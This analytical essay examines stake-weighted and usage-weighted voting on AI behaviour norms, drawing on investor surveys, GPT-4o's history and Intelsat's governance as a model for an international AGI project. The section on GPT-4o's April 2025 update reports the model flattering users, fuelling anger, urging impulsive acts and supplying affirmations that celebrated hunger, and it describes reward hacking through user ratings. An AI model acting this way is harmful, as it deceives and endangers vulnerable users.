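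Sharma and colleagues report that different voting rules led to different winning options in the image experiment. The totals can produce different winners even though the same option led the first-round averages in every group. But each group with unequal tokens had only about five large holders, so the winner could depend on who received the most tokens in the draw.

Groups that might have held unequal shares of tokens in a real distribution did disagree in the debate experiment. Republicans put less weight than Democrats on specific facts and more on a feedback loop, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.08 and p = 0.05). The team separately interviewed ten journalists, who cared more about emotion and narrative than the public did. If media companies had bought most of the tokens, the model might have described the debate's heated exchanges in more detail than the policies.

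Everyone who voted on the debate already used generative AI, so the experiment also included no affected non-holders, such as a candidate whose words the model garbles.

### What professional investors want

Applying the formula to real stakeholders requires *h* − *s*, the gap in opinion between people with a large stake and everyone else. The most useful recent figures come from Just Capital, a non-profit that polls Americans about how companies should behave. For its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), it surveyed 1,000 adults, about 100 professional investors and 105 company executives and directors in April 2026. Its January survey, reported in *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), had samples of almost the same size.

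The table applies the experiments' unequal distribution to these answers, as if investors were a fifth of the voters and held four-fifths of the tokens. The first two columns of figures are survey results and the other three are calculations, all in per cent. The question on oversight is from January and the others are from April.

| Proposal | Public in favour | Investors in favour | Result by head | Result under quadratic voting | Result by tokens |
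|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should spend more than 5 per cent of their AI investment on safety | 59 | 56 | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Data centres should compensate local communities for energy costs and environmental harm | 76 | 77 | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| Companies should spend more than 5 per cent of their AI investment on workers whom AI displaces | 58 | 43 | 55 | 51 | 46 |
| AI should have more oversight than social media had | 59 | 79 | 63 | 69 | 75 |

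Weighting votes by stake moves the result by less than two points on safety spending and data centres. On help for displaced workers, it turns a majority into a minority, as the objection predicts. It also makes a large difference on oversight, but towards stricter rules. Investors wanted more oversight than the public did, and so did executives, at 78 per cent.

Executives were much further from the public on displaced workers. Only 17 per cent wanted companies to spend that much. If executives replaced the investors in the table, support counted by tokens would fall to 25 per cent.

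As a rule of thumb, a proposal that 55 per cent of voters support still passes when votes are weighted by tokens, unless support among large holders is more than about eight percentage points lower than among everyone else. Under quadratic voting, the gap would have to be about 17 points for the proposal to fail.

The sample had only about 100 investors, so each of their figures could be off by about ten points. The gaps of 15 and 20 points are too big to be chance alone. But the three-point gap on safety spending could really be as large as 13 points, and the proposal would then narrowly fail when counted by tokens. An earlier survey, Just Capital (2025), found majorities of both groups in favour of spending more than 5 per cent on safety, which makes a 13-point gap less likely.

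About half of the investors surveyed in April managed institutional portfolios or held director-level jobs, and most of the rest were analysts. They may not be especially rich, but people in such jobs help decide how funds vote their clients' shares, so their opinions arguably matter more at a shareholders' meeting than those of a wealthy person who never votes. The public sample is more of a problem, because Just Capital included only people who used AI or had some interest in it, about 80 per cent of those it approached. The other 20 per cent probably include many affected non-holders, and these figures leave out their views.

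Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), a wider survey from that autumn, helps to show which gaps are large. It covered 2,052 adults, 98 investors and analysts at a charity's investment conference, and 111 executives. Most of the public wanted government action in every policy area listed. At least 79 per cent of investors and executives backed rules against misinformation, but they were less keen on taxing AI or its profits and on extended payments to displaced workers.

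In general, investors agreed with the public about preventing harm but disagreed about who should get the money. This fits both the case for giving people with an economic stake a say and the main weakness of that case. Misinformation or a serious accident can lower the value of an investor's holdings, while a payment to a laid-off clerk comes out of profits. The division is not clean, though. When Just Capital asked in April how companies should use their gains from AI, 67 per cent of investors and 63 per cent of the public put reinvestment in the workforce among their top three priorities. They differed more on lower prices for customers, which 46 per cent of investors and 57 per cent of the public chose.

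Investors' opinions may also follow the market. The proportion who were highly concerned about AI's effects on jobs, wages and inequality fell from 58 per cent in autumn 2025 to 38 per cent in January 2026, then rose to 55 per cent in April. Just Capital suggests that strong returns on AI stocks explain the dip. The fall is weak evidence because it coincided with a change in how Just Capital recruited investors, but the rise doesn't have that problem, since the same recruiter supplied the January and April samples. If Just Capital is right, a vote by stake in January could have produced a weaker rule than one in April, even if the risk to workers had not changed.

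Most of these questions concern budgets, taxes and oversight, not behaviour norms. The closest question in the April survey was about which safety risks were most threatening. The public, investors and executives all ranked malicious use in the top two, along with misinformation and manipulation. Investors and the public might therefore vote much the same way on a rule against helping people make bombs. The answers don't show how either group would vote on a tobacco company's business plan, or on whether a model should check before it emails a supplier.

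### Income and heavy use

There is less evidence on wealth itself. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses support for regulation in countries including Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. It treats income, education and occupation as separate factors, which is sensible because richer people also tend to have more schooling and different jobs. But support for regulation in general is a poor predictor of which particular norms people favour. For example, two people who both want strict regulation can disagree about whether a chatbot should lecture its user on smoking.

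*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which examines attitudes to European rules, found that people's support for legal requirements depended largely on whether they thought existing regulation was adequate. Demographic differences played a larger part among people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. Many investors probably belong in that group, since 94 per cent of those in Just Capital's January survey expected AI to be good for society overall, compared with 66 per cent of the public. Demographic differences might therefore matter more if people voted by shares than if each person had one vote, but this is an inference that the European study didn't test.

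When stake means usage, the best evidence concerns whether companies should build AI systems that have experiences of their own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that members of the public who used generative AI more often were more in favour of developing such systems and more opposed to discouraging or banning them. They also tended to expect these systems to treat people more morally than other AI would, and were less inclined to think them more dangerous. Weighting votes by usage would therefore produce more support for building them than giving each person one vote.

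The study does not show that using AI changes people's minds, since enthusiasts may use it more. Which came first makes no difference to a vote. Among AI researchers, heavier users were also more in favour of developers trying to build such systems, but their answers to the other questions did not differ significantly from those of lighter users. Perhaps people who already know a lot about AI learn less about it from daily use.

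Weighting by usage would also give younger people more votes. Just Capital found in April that Generation Z and millennials were the most likely to use AI and that baby boomers and older people were the least likely, although nearly 60 per cent of them used it in some way. In January, 58 per cent of millennials said they were excited about AI, while 51 per cent of boomers were sceptical. Weighting by shares would usually favour older people, because people build up investments over a lifetime. The same norm could then pass in a vote weighted by usage and fail in one weighted by shares, so whoever chose the measure of stake would have a lot of influence over the result.

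## GPT-4o and the influence of its heaviest users

OpenAI has never held a binding vote on how ChatGPT should behave, but users still influence its behavior by rating answers, choosing between models, and paying for subscriptions or cancelling them. The history of GPT-4o gives some idea of how strong this influence is. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In between, OpenAI twice reversed a decision about the model within days of making it.

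### An update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

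OpenAI traced the problem partly to users' ratings. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe or consistent with the Model Spec. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that an answer went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

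The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and nobody had proposed changing that rule. The ratings helped to override it in practice.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. A small number of ordinary users had also tried it and seemed to like it. The company sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had concentrated too much on short-term feedback and that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. It also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults.

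### Counting ratings in a town of 100

OpenAI did not explain how it combined ratings from frequent and infrequent raters. If each rating counts equally, someone who rates 100 answers has 100 times as much influence as someone who rates one, and people who never use the product have none.

Imagine a town of 100 people and a model that can be either flattering or frank:

| Group | People | Ratings from each person | People who prefer flattery |
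|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 100 | 8 |
| Light users | 40 | 1 | 12 |
| Non-users | 50 | 0 | 5 |

If everyone rates according to their preference, the result depends on how the company counts:

| Method of counting | Support for flattery |
|---|---|
| Every rating counts once | 78% |
| Each user counts as the square root of their number of ratings | 66% |
| No user can have more than two ratings counted | 47% |
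| Every user counts once | 40% |
| Every resident counts once | 25% |

The heavy users make up a fifth of all users but give 96 per cent of the ratings. Square-root weighting, which the Inclusive.AI experiments applied to tokens, is too weak to change the result here, but a cap like the one at the Bank of the United States does change it, provided nobody opens a second account.

The count also changes as people leave. Suppose the two heavy users who prefer frankness get tired of the flattery and stop using the model. The share of ratings that favour flattery then rises from 78 to 97 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

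But counting people equally might not have prevented the April update. If nearly everyone gives a thumbs-up to praise, any of these methods will favor flattery. The users in OpenAI's trial liked the model, and the company has not suggested that they used it unusually heavily. The update is therefore better evidence against relying on people's immediate reactions than against letting heavy users count for more. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model that exploits quirks in its evaluators to look better without improving.

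### How unevenly people use AI

Real use of ChatGPT is uneven too. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs 20 dollars a month, by how much reasoning the model does for them. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median subscriber. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as the median subscriber, and would have 15 times the say in a vote weighted by this measure. People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

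The differences between countries are larger. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so that 1 means average use. In September 2025 it reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. If votes followed use, a working-age person in Singapore would have about 23 times as many as one in Nigeria. India still ranked second in total use, with 5.8 per cent, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. If countries voted by usage, as members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did, India would have about a third of the votes it would have if votes were allotted by population.

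Anthropic (2026) reported in January that national income per person accounts for most of the variation in use between countries, and saw no sign that low-use countries were catching up. By February the gap had widened slightly, with the top 20 countries accounting for 48 per cent of use after adjusting for population, up from 45 per cent (Anthropic, 2026).

ChatGPT seems to be spreading more evenly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) found that it had reached about a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025 and was growing faster in poorer countries. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that countries with low use per person were gradually catching up. Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the most reasoning on average, but a 20-dollar subscription is expensive there, so perhaps only the keenest users subscribe.

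Claude and ChatGPT also attract different kinds of work. About 30 per cent of the Claude users Anthropic (2026) surveyed had computing or mathematical jobs, and such work made up roughly the same share of Claude use. Those jobs make up only 4 per cent of American employment. Programming was a fairly small part of ChatGPT use, while practical guidance, finding information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. Weighting votes by usage would therefore favour programmers much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

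The weight given to each group of users also depends on whether usage is measured in conversations or in text. In Anthropic's June figures, work conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations involved about twice as much text as those on tasks from the worst-paid third. Counting text instead of conversations would therefore roughly double the weight of the best-paid work relative to the worst-paid. Companies' own use could shift the balance further, but OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes it because it covers only accounts that individuals manage.

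### GPT-4o's return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Users lost the old models without notice, as soon as their accounts received the new one (Willison, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported criticism from thousands of users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

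Some subscribers cancelled, which alone would have told OpenAI little about why, but users also complained at length. On 8 August, chief executive Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the model would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had access. People with free accounts did not get it back, however much they had relied on it.

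On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said feedback from some paying users had earlier led it to bring the model back, and had then shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the settings that let people make them warmer. Most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that 0.1 per cent could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage may also understate the model's popularity among people who could choose it. If it refers to all users, and only the paying users could choose GPT-4o, then with one in 20 paying, 2 per cent of those with the option would have used it.

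Users protested again. On a live podcast a week before the retirement, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement on 13 February, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms, although developers could still use the model through the company's programming interface. Some users had begun building their own versions that way.

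In August OpenAI had responded to how strongly some users felt, and in January it justified its decision by pointing to how few of them there were. Both are reasonable considerations, but no rule required the company to take either into account.

### What heavy users know and what they want

People who use a model every day notice things that occasional users miss. Anthropic found that people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, even when it compared similar tasks, models and countries. Part of that gap may exist because people who get poor results leave, and Anthropic relied on Claude to judge which conversations succeeded. Still, someone with a year's experience probably has a better idea than a new user of how a change to the model will affect their work.

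Heavy users can also lose much more than other users. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said some people might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. She thought a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. With one vote per user, hundreds of millions of people who barely noticed the change could have outvoted the heavy users, which is the same problem that Angell and Huseby's three voters had.

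The heaviest users' case is strongest when they want an option for themselves. Keeping GPT-4o available to subscribers mainly affects the people who choose it and the company that pays to run it. But in April, user ratings helped change the default for everyone, including people who had never rated a response.

But usage is a poor measure of how much a norm matters to someone. A programmer may rate 100 pieces of code and care very little about flattery. Someone in a crisis may open ChatGPT once, get an answer that makes things worse, and never rate it. The programmer's ratings may not affect how the model treats people in distress, but if the company allocated votes on that question by usage, the programmer would get 100 times as many as the person in crisis.

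Heavy users may also want something that harms them. GPT-4o's supporters disliked GPT-5.2 partly because of its added protections, which screen for possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship that some of them had formed with the older model. An adult can reasonably say that this is their own business, and OpenAI says it wants to treat adults like adults. But the people who most want a protection removed may include those it was meant to protect.

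A model's responses can also harm people other than the user. If a model assures an angry man that he is right to cut off his brother, the brother loses something too, but he can't rate the response. In August 2025, the month GPT-4o returned, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. A family in this position can go to court, but the harm to them doesn't appear in ratings and usage data, which record only what the user did.

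Counting every resident of the imaginary town would include the brother but give him the same weight as a neighbour whom the model never affects. The proportionality principle would give more weight to him and to a lonely user who depends on the model. To apply it, the company would have to know a good deal about both of them.

### Ratings and ballots

GPT-4o's history shows that a small group with a strong interest can get a large company to change course, at least for a while. The protesters got six more months with the model and a lasting influence on its successors, but no right to keep it.

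The episode is much weaker evidence about what would happen if people formally voted in proportion to usage. Someone who presses thumbs-up is approving one answer, and may not know that it could affect what other people get. The same person might enjoy a compliment and still vote for a rule against flattery. In a formal vote, people would at least be voting on the rule itself. Heavy users do differ from other people on some survey questions, but nobody asked them to vote on a rule against flattery.

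The effect of usage is also hard to isolate. The April update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. In August, a fault in the system that chose between GPT-5's models made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of the first day, according to a post by Altman that Willison (2025) reproduces. Some of the anger was about this fault and about limits on use. The people who complained loudest may not have been the heaviest users either, since anyone can upvote a Reddit post.

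Most importantly, OpenAI could always overrule its users, and it withdrew the flattering model within days of releasing it. If heavy users had held binding votes in proportion to their use, and had liked the new version as much as the trial participants did, they could have kept it.

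## Intelsat, where votes followed usage, and its proposed successor for AI

Intelsat was a consortium of countries that owned and ran the first global satellite network, which carried telephone calls and television between continents. Unlike ChatGPT's users, its members had binding votes in proportion to their use of it. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964, and its members owned it until 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as one model for countries that might want to build AGI together.

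Each government could join directly or name a telecommunications body to invest and vote on its behalf. Many chose a post office or a state telephone authority. The United States chose COMSAT, a private company that Congress had authorized in 1962 to get the network built. Telephone companies and other carriers owned half of COMSAT and public shareholders owned the rest, although the President appointed three of its 15 directors.

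### Votes estimated from telephone calls

A member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The network did not exist yet, so the founders estimated each country's future use from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1 per cent and reports that it could never fall below 50.5, but these figures are inconsistent. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and existing members' quotas shrank proportionally to make room, so the United States would always keep at least 83 per cent of its original quota. For an original quota of 60.1 per cent, that minimum is 49.9. But the quota list in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial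 Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives 61.0, which makes the minimum 50.6. Two digits were probably swapped. With 50.6 per cent the United States could always win a routine vote alone, whereas with 49.9 it might one day have needed an ally.

Fourteen kinds of decision could pass only with at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, which at the start meant 73.5 votes out of 100. These decisions included the choice of satellites, budgets, large contracts, launches and the rates that users paid. If the governing committee could not agree within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for some decisions needed to get the network running.

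| Votes, in per cent | United States | Canada, Australia and Japan | Europe | Later members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 61.0 | 8.5 | 30.5 | 0 |
| If later members took all 17 per cent | 50.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 | 17.0 |

Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. At first, the United States needed some European support for an important decision, but after 60 days it could pass certain budgets, contracts and launches with those three countries alone. Europe could only delay these decisions. The other members could not pass anything important without the United States, because they had only 39 votes combined.

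The protection for Europe also weakened as the consortium grew. Later members that together held 17 per cent could have supplied the extra 12.5 per cent the United States needed without any European votes, provided they had seats. A country with a quota below 1.5 per cent had to join with others to get a seat. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

### The American cap and the second count

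The 1964 terms were temporary, and the permanent ones that took effect in 1973 gave the United States much less power. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), a board of governors ran the network. A governor's votes depended on how much the countries he represented used it, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The other governors shared any excess equally.

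Suppose the United States had been entitled to 50 per cent of the votes and the board had 24 other governors. Each of the 24 would have gained about 0.4 of a percentage point, so a governor for five small countries, each with the minimum investment of 0.05 per cent, would have gone from 0.25 per cent to about 0.67. Any five countries in a region could share a governor this way, however little they used the network, up to a limit of five such governors.

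The board could pass an important proposal in either of two ways. At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes could approve it, or all but three of the governors could approve it, however many votes they held. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could prevent approval by the first method alone, but it needed three other governors to join it to prevent approval by the second. It also needed other governors' support to pass a proposal.

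Governments also met in an assembly, and the investing bodies had their own meeting, each with one vote per member. Forethought describes the investors' meeting as weighted by usage, but the agreement gives each investor one vote. The investors' meeting set general rules on charges and access, on the board's recommendation. The assembly confirmed the chief executive and decided whether the network could offer certain specialised services, but it could only make recommendations on general policy. The board, where votes were weighted by usage, controlled budgets and contracts.

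Once the assembly had approved an amendment to the agreement, two-thirds of the countries had to ratify it, and those countries had to hold two-thirds of the investment. But if 85 per cent of countries ratified it, the amendment took effect however little they had invested.

### What poorer countries gained

Poorer countries probably gained more from where the satellites were and what they cost to use than from their votes in Intelsat. AT&T, which dominated American telephony, had planned its own network of satellites in lower orbits. That network would have needed expensive ground stations, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve countries that made few calls. The American government wanted to reach those countries as part of its contest with the Soviet Union, so it pushed for satellites that stay above one point on the Equator, which work with simpler ground stations.

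The 1971 agreement also required Intelsat to charge everyone the same rate for the same type of use. When competition forced prices down on busy routes between rich countries, poorer countries got the lower prices too. By the mid-1990s, the network reached nearly every populated place on earth (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*).

American officials had kept developing countries out of the original negotiations, partly because they expected those countries to ask for one vote each. Developing countries still did well, because the United States wanted their goodwill and later because of the rule on equal rates. This counts in favour of Intelsat but not of voting by usage, which would have given a country with few telephones very little influence over American policy or the rule on rates.

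By the 1980s, private companies could afford their own satellites, and undersea fibre-optic cables were beginning to carry calls. According to Hecker's testimony to Congress, *Telecommunications* (2005), the new satellite companies complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Many of Intelsat's investors were state telephone companies that also decided which satellite operators could enter their countries. Some members thought that an organisation of governments made business decisions too slowly.

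Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company. The next year, Congress passed a law that made Intelsat's licences to serve the American market depend on how it privatised, which gave the United States leverage that no voting cap could limit. Forethought adds that the United States had much less interest in winning over developing countries after the Cold War ended, and that rich countries in general no longer supported the consortium. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its business to a company in Bermuda, and its members received shares in proportion to their investment. Private investors bought the company for 5 billion dollars in 2005.

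The change alarmed countries that depended on Intelsat for their international calls. A small treaty organisation remained to oversee the new owner, and contracts guaranteed these countries service at rates no higher than before. Katkin considered the remaining risk remote, partly because the guarantees would survive the company's bankruptcy. By then, an enforceable promise about price was more useful to a poor country than a fraction of one per cent of the votes.

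### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a plan with a draft treaty. The plan is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also important to that supply, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

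Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The plan divides the project's equity, and with it the votes, as follows:

| Holder | Part of the equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Anyone who buys it, in stages | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

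A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Countries in good standing share the reserved 10 per cent, half of it equally and half in proportion to population. Companies and individuals can invest, but unlike the investors in Bostrom's open global investment model, they get no votes.

Forethought chose the 52 per cent American share in its proposal because it thinks the United States would not join otherwise. The figure is not an estimate of how much Americans will use AGI or be affected by it, whereas the American quota at Intelsat was at least an estimate of how much Americans would use the satellites.

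### Who can pass or block a change

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States decides them alone. "Major decisions" need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. They include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model, and setting its alignment targets (the basic content of its specification). They do not include budgets, although budgets needed allied support at Intelsat.

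The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but, unlike the main proposal, does not require the founders' agreement. That leaves only the two-thirds rule to restrain the United States, and whether it can depends on how much of the equity carries votes.

The United States, with 52 percent of the equity, has at least two-thirds of the votes by itself if no more than 78 percent of the equity carries votes, because 52 is two-thirds of 78.

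| Equity that carries votes | *V* | American share of votes | Extra points the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All but the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| The founders' and the reserved 10% | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States always has a veto, because the other holders together never have two-thirds of the vote. They can block the United States in the top two rows if enough of them vote together, but in the bottom two rows they can't block it even if they all do.

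Those bottom rows are plausible, since they apply at the very beginning, before anyone has bought equity, and also if companies buy all the equity on sale. If the reserved equity carries no votes, the same result requires only that 12 of the 23 points be unsold or in private hands. The draft treaty would then let the United States make major decisions alone, including writing the first alignment targets, amending the treaty and deciding which countries are in good standing.

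There are some signs that the reserved equity would not carry votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, while countries outside would get only a share of the profits, access to some models and certain promises. The board would consist of countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, and the reserved equity is a gift rather than an investment. But the main proposal gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which is correct only if all the equity carries votes.

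Requiring six founders solves most of this. The United States then needs five of the other eight to change the alignment targets, and any four founders can block a change. If the eight split their 15 per cent equally, the United States and five of them hold 61.4 per cent of the equity. That is enough to pass a change if the reserved equity has no votes, but 5.3 points short if all the equity votes.

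Another solution would be to copy Intelsat's 1964 wording. Requiring 12.5 per cent more than the largest member's votes still prevents that member from deciding alone as its share grows, whereas a fixed two-thirds threshold fails once the share reaches two-thirds. In the bottom row, the United States would need more than half of the other founders' votes.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder's leader would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. If the encryption is technically feasible, six founders would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. These safeguards would give the allies some power even if the United States won every vote, unless it already had a complete copy of the weights.

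### What the second count protects

With the founders' vote, the plan requires a kind of double majority, like the one for projects at Tulare. This vote protects small holders because a large holder cannot gain more votes in it by buying a larger stake. New Zealand has one vote among the founders whether it owns 2 per cent of the project or 0.2 per cent.

But a double majority can also reject changes that would do good. In the earlier example of 1,000 owners and their profitable behaviour norm, most voters lose in all three versions, so a double majority rejects them all. This is the right result in the two versions where the harm is ten times the profit, but when the norm costs everyone only 10 cents, the profit outweighs the harm and the norm should pass.

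A veto does little to help someone whom an existing norm already harms. Suppose the company that builds the AGI lets it cancel suppliers' contracts without checking with a person, and several small members want to forbid this. They need two-thirds of the votes, which they can't reach without the United States. If they fail, the company's own text presumably stands.

The second count also protects only the people it includes. At Tulare it left out tenants, while Intelsat's amendment rule included every member country. Forethought's plan counts only the nine founders, so Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, with about 90 million people, could block a change to the alignment targets. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, with more than 2 billion people, could not block one on their own even if they bought all the equity on sale.

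The nine founding countries have about 9 per cent of the world's people but hold 67 of the 100 equity points, just over two-thirds. If all nine agree, they win even when every other country votes against them with all the remaining equity.

### The case for a restricted club

Forethought admits with regret that its group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that nothing fairer may be feasible. The United States leads in AI and could refuse any plan that took away its control, and the most likely alternative is that Americans build AGI without giving other countries any say. A small group can also reach agreement faster. The Intelsat negotiators took two years, and negotiators over AGI may not have much longer.

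The history gives this defence some support. The United States could have built a satellite network by itself, but it accepted limits on its power because it wanted things it could not get alone. It may have more to gain from allies this time, because the Netherlands makes machines that the best chip factories need. Allies could also share the cost, and a single training run might cost 1 trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

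The plan also has an advantage over stake-weighted voting in a company, because governments cast the votes and most citizens of the founding countries can vote their government out without owning anything. This gives a poor person in Ohio or Osaka at least an indirect say over the alignment targets, which they would not have at Meta or Anthropic.

A critic can accept all of this and still object to the founders' list. Feasibility explains why the United States would have a veto, but not why India would have none of the protection that New Zealand gets. A second count that included every member, as Intelsat's amendment rule did, would leave the American veto intact. It would slow agreement, and it might let authoritarian governments jointly block a good rule, which Forethought wants to avoid. But India, Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, so a preference for democracies doesn't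 explain their absence. The founders are on the list because they share intelligence or supply chips, and neither has much to do with whose lives the norms will affect.

Voting power per person would also be very unequal. If India bought nothing and the reserved equity carried votes, India would have about 1 per cent of the votes, and an American would have more than 200 times as much voting power as an Indian. Forethought rejects one vote per country because it would create the same kind of imbalance in favour of small countries. India could buy more equity, but if the project raised 1 trillion dollars, each percentage point would cost 10 billion dollars, more than the annual output of dozens of countries.

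Intelsat is also a poor guide to voting on alignment targets, because its members voted on equipment, budgets and charges, not on what people could say over the telephone. They paid in proportion to their votes, much like the landowners at Tulare. Alignment targets would affect what an AGI says and does for everyone who uses it, and for many who don't. A country's telephone traffic or equity is a much worse measure of its interest in those targets than of its interest in how a satellite system is run.

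Staying out of the AGI project would also be harder than staying out of Intelsat. A country could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, and cables gave it another way to make calls. The AGI project is meant to be a monopoly, at least for a time, and countries not in good standing would lose all trade related to AI. Countries that cooperate without joining would get a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Enforcing that promise is a major decision, so it would be up to the members.

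Forethought's answer to several of these objections is that its terms are temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. A country can give up a majority in this way, as the United States did when it accepted Intelsat's 40 per cent cap. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the allies bargained for a later negotiation because they expected to be stronger by then. With AGI, the leading country might be much further ahead after five years. The draft treaty sets a deadline for the permanent terms but no rule for what happens if the members miss it, so the United States could keep its 52 per cent by failing to agree.
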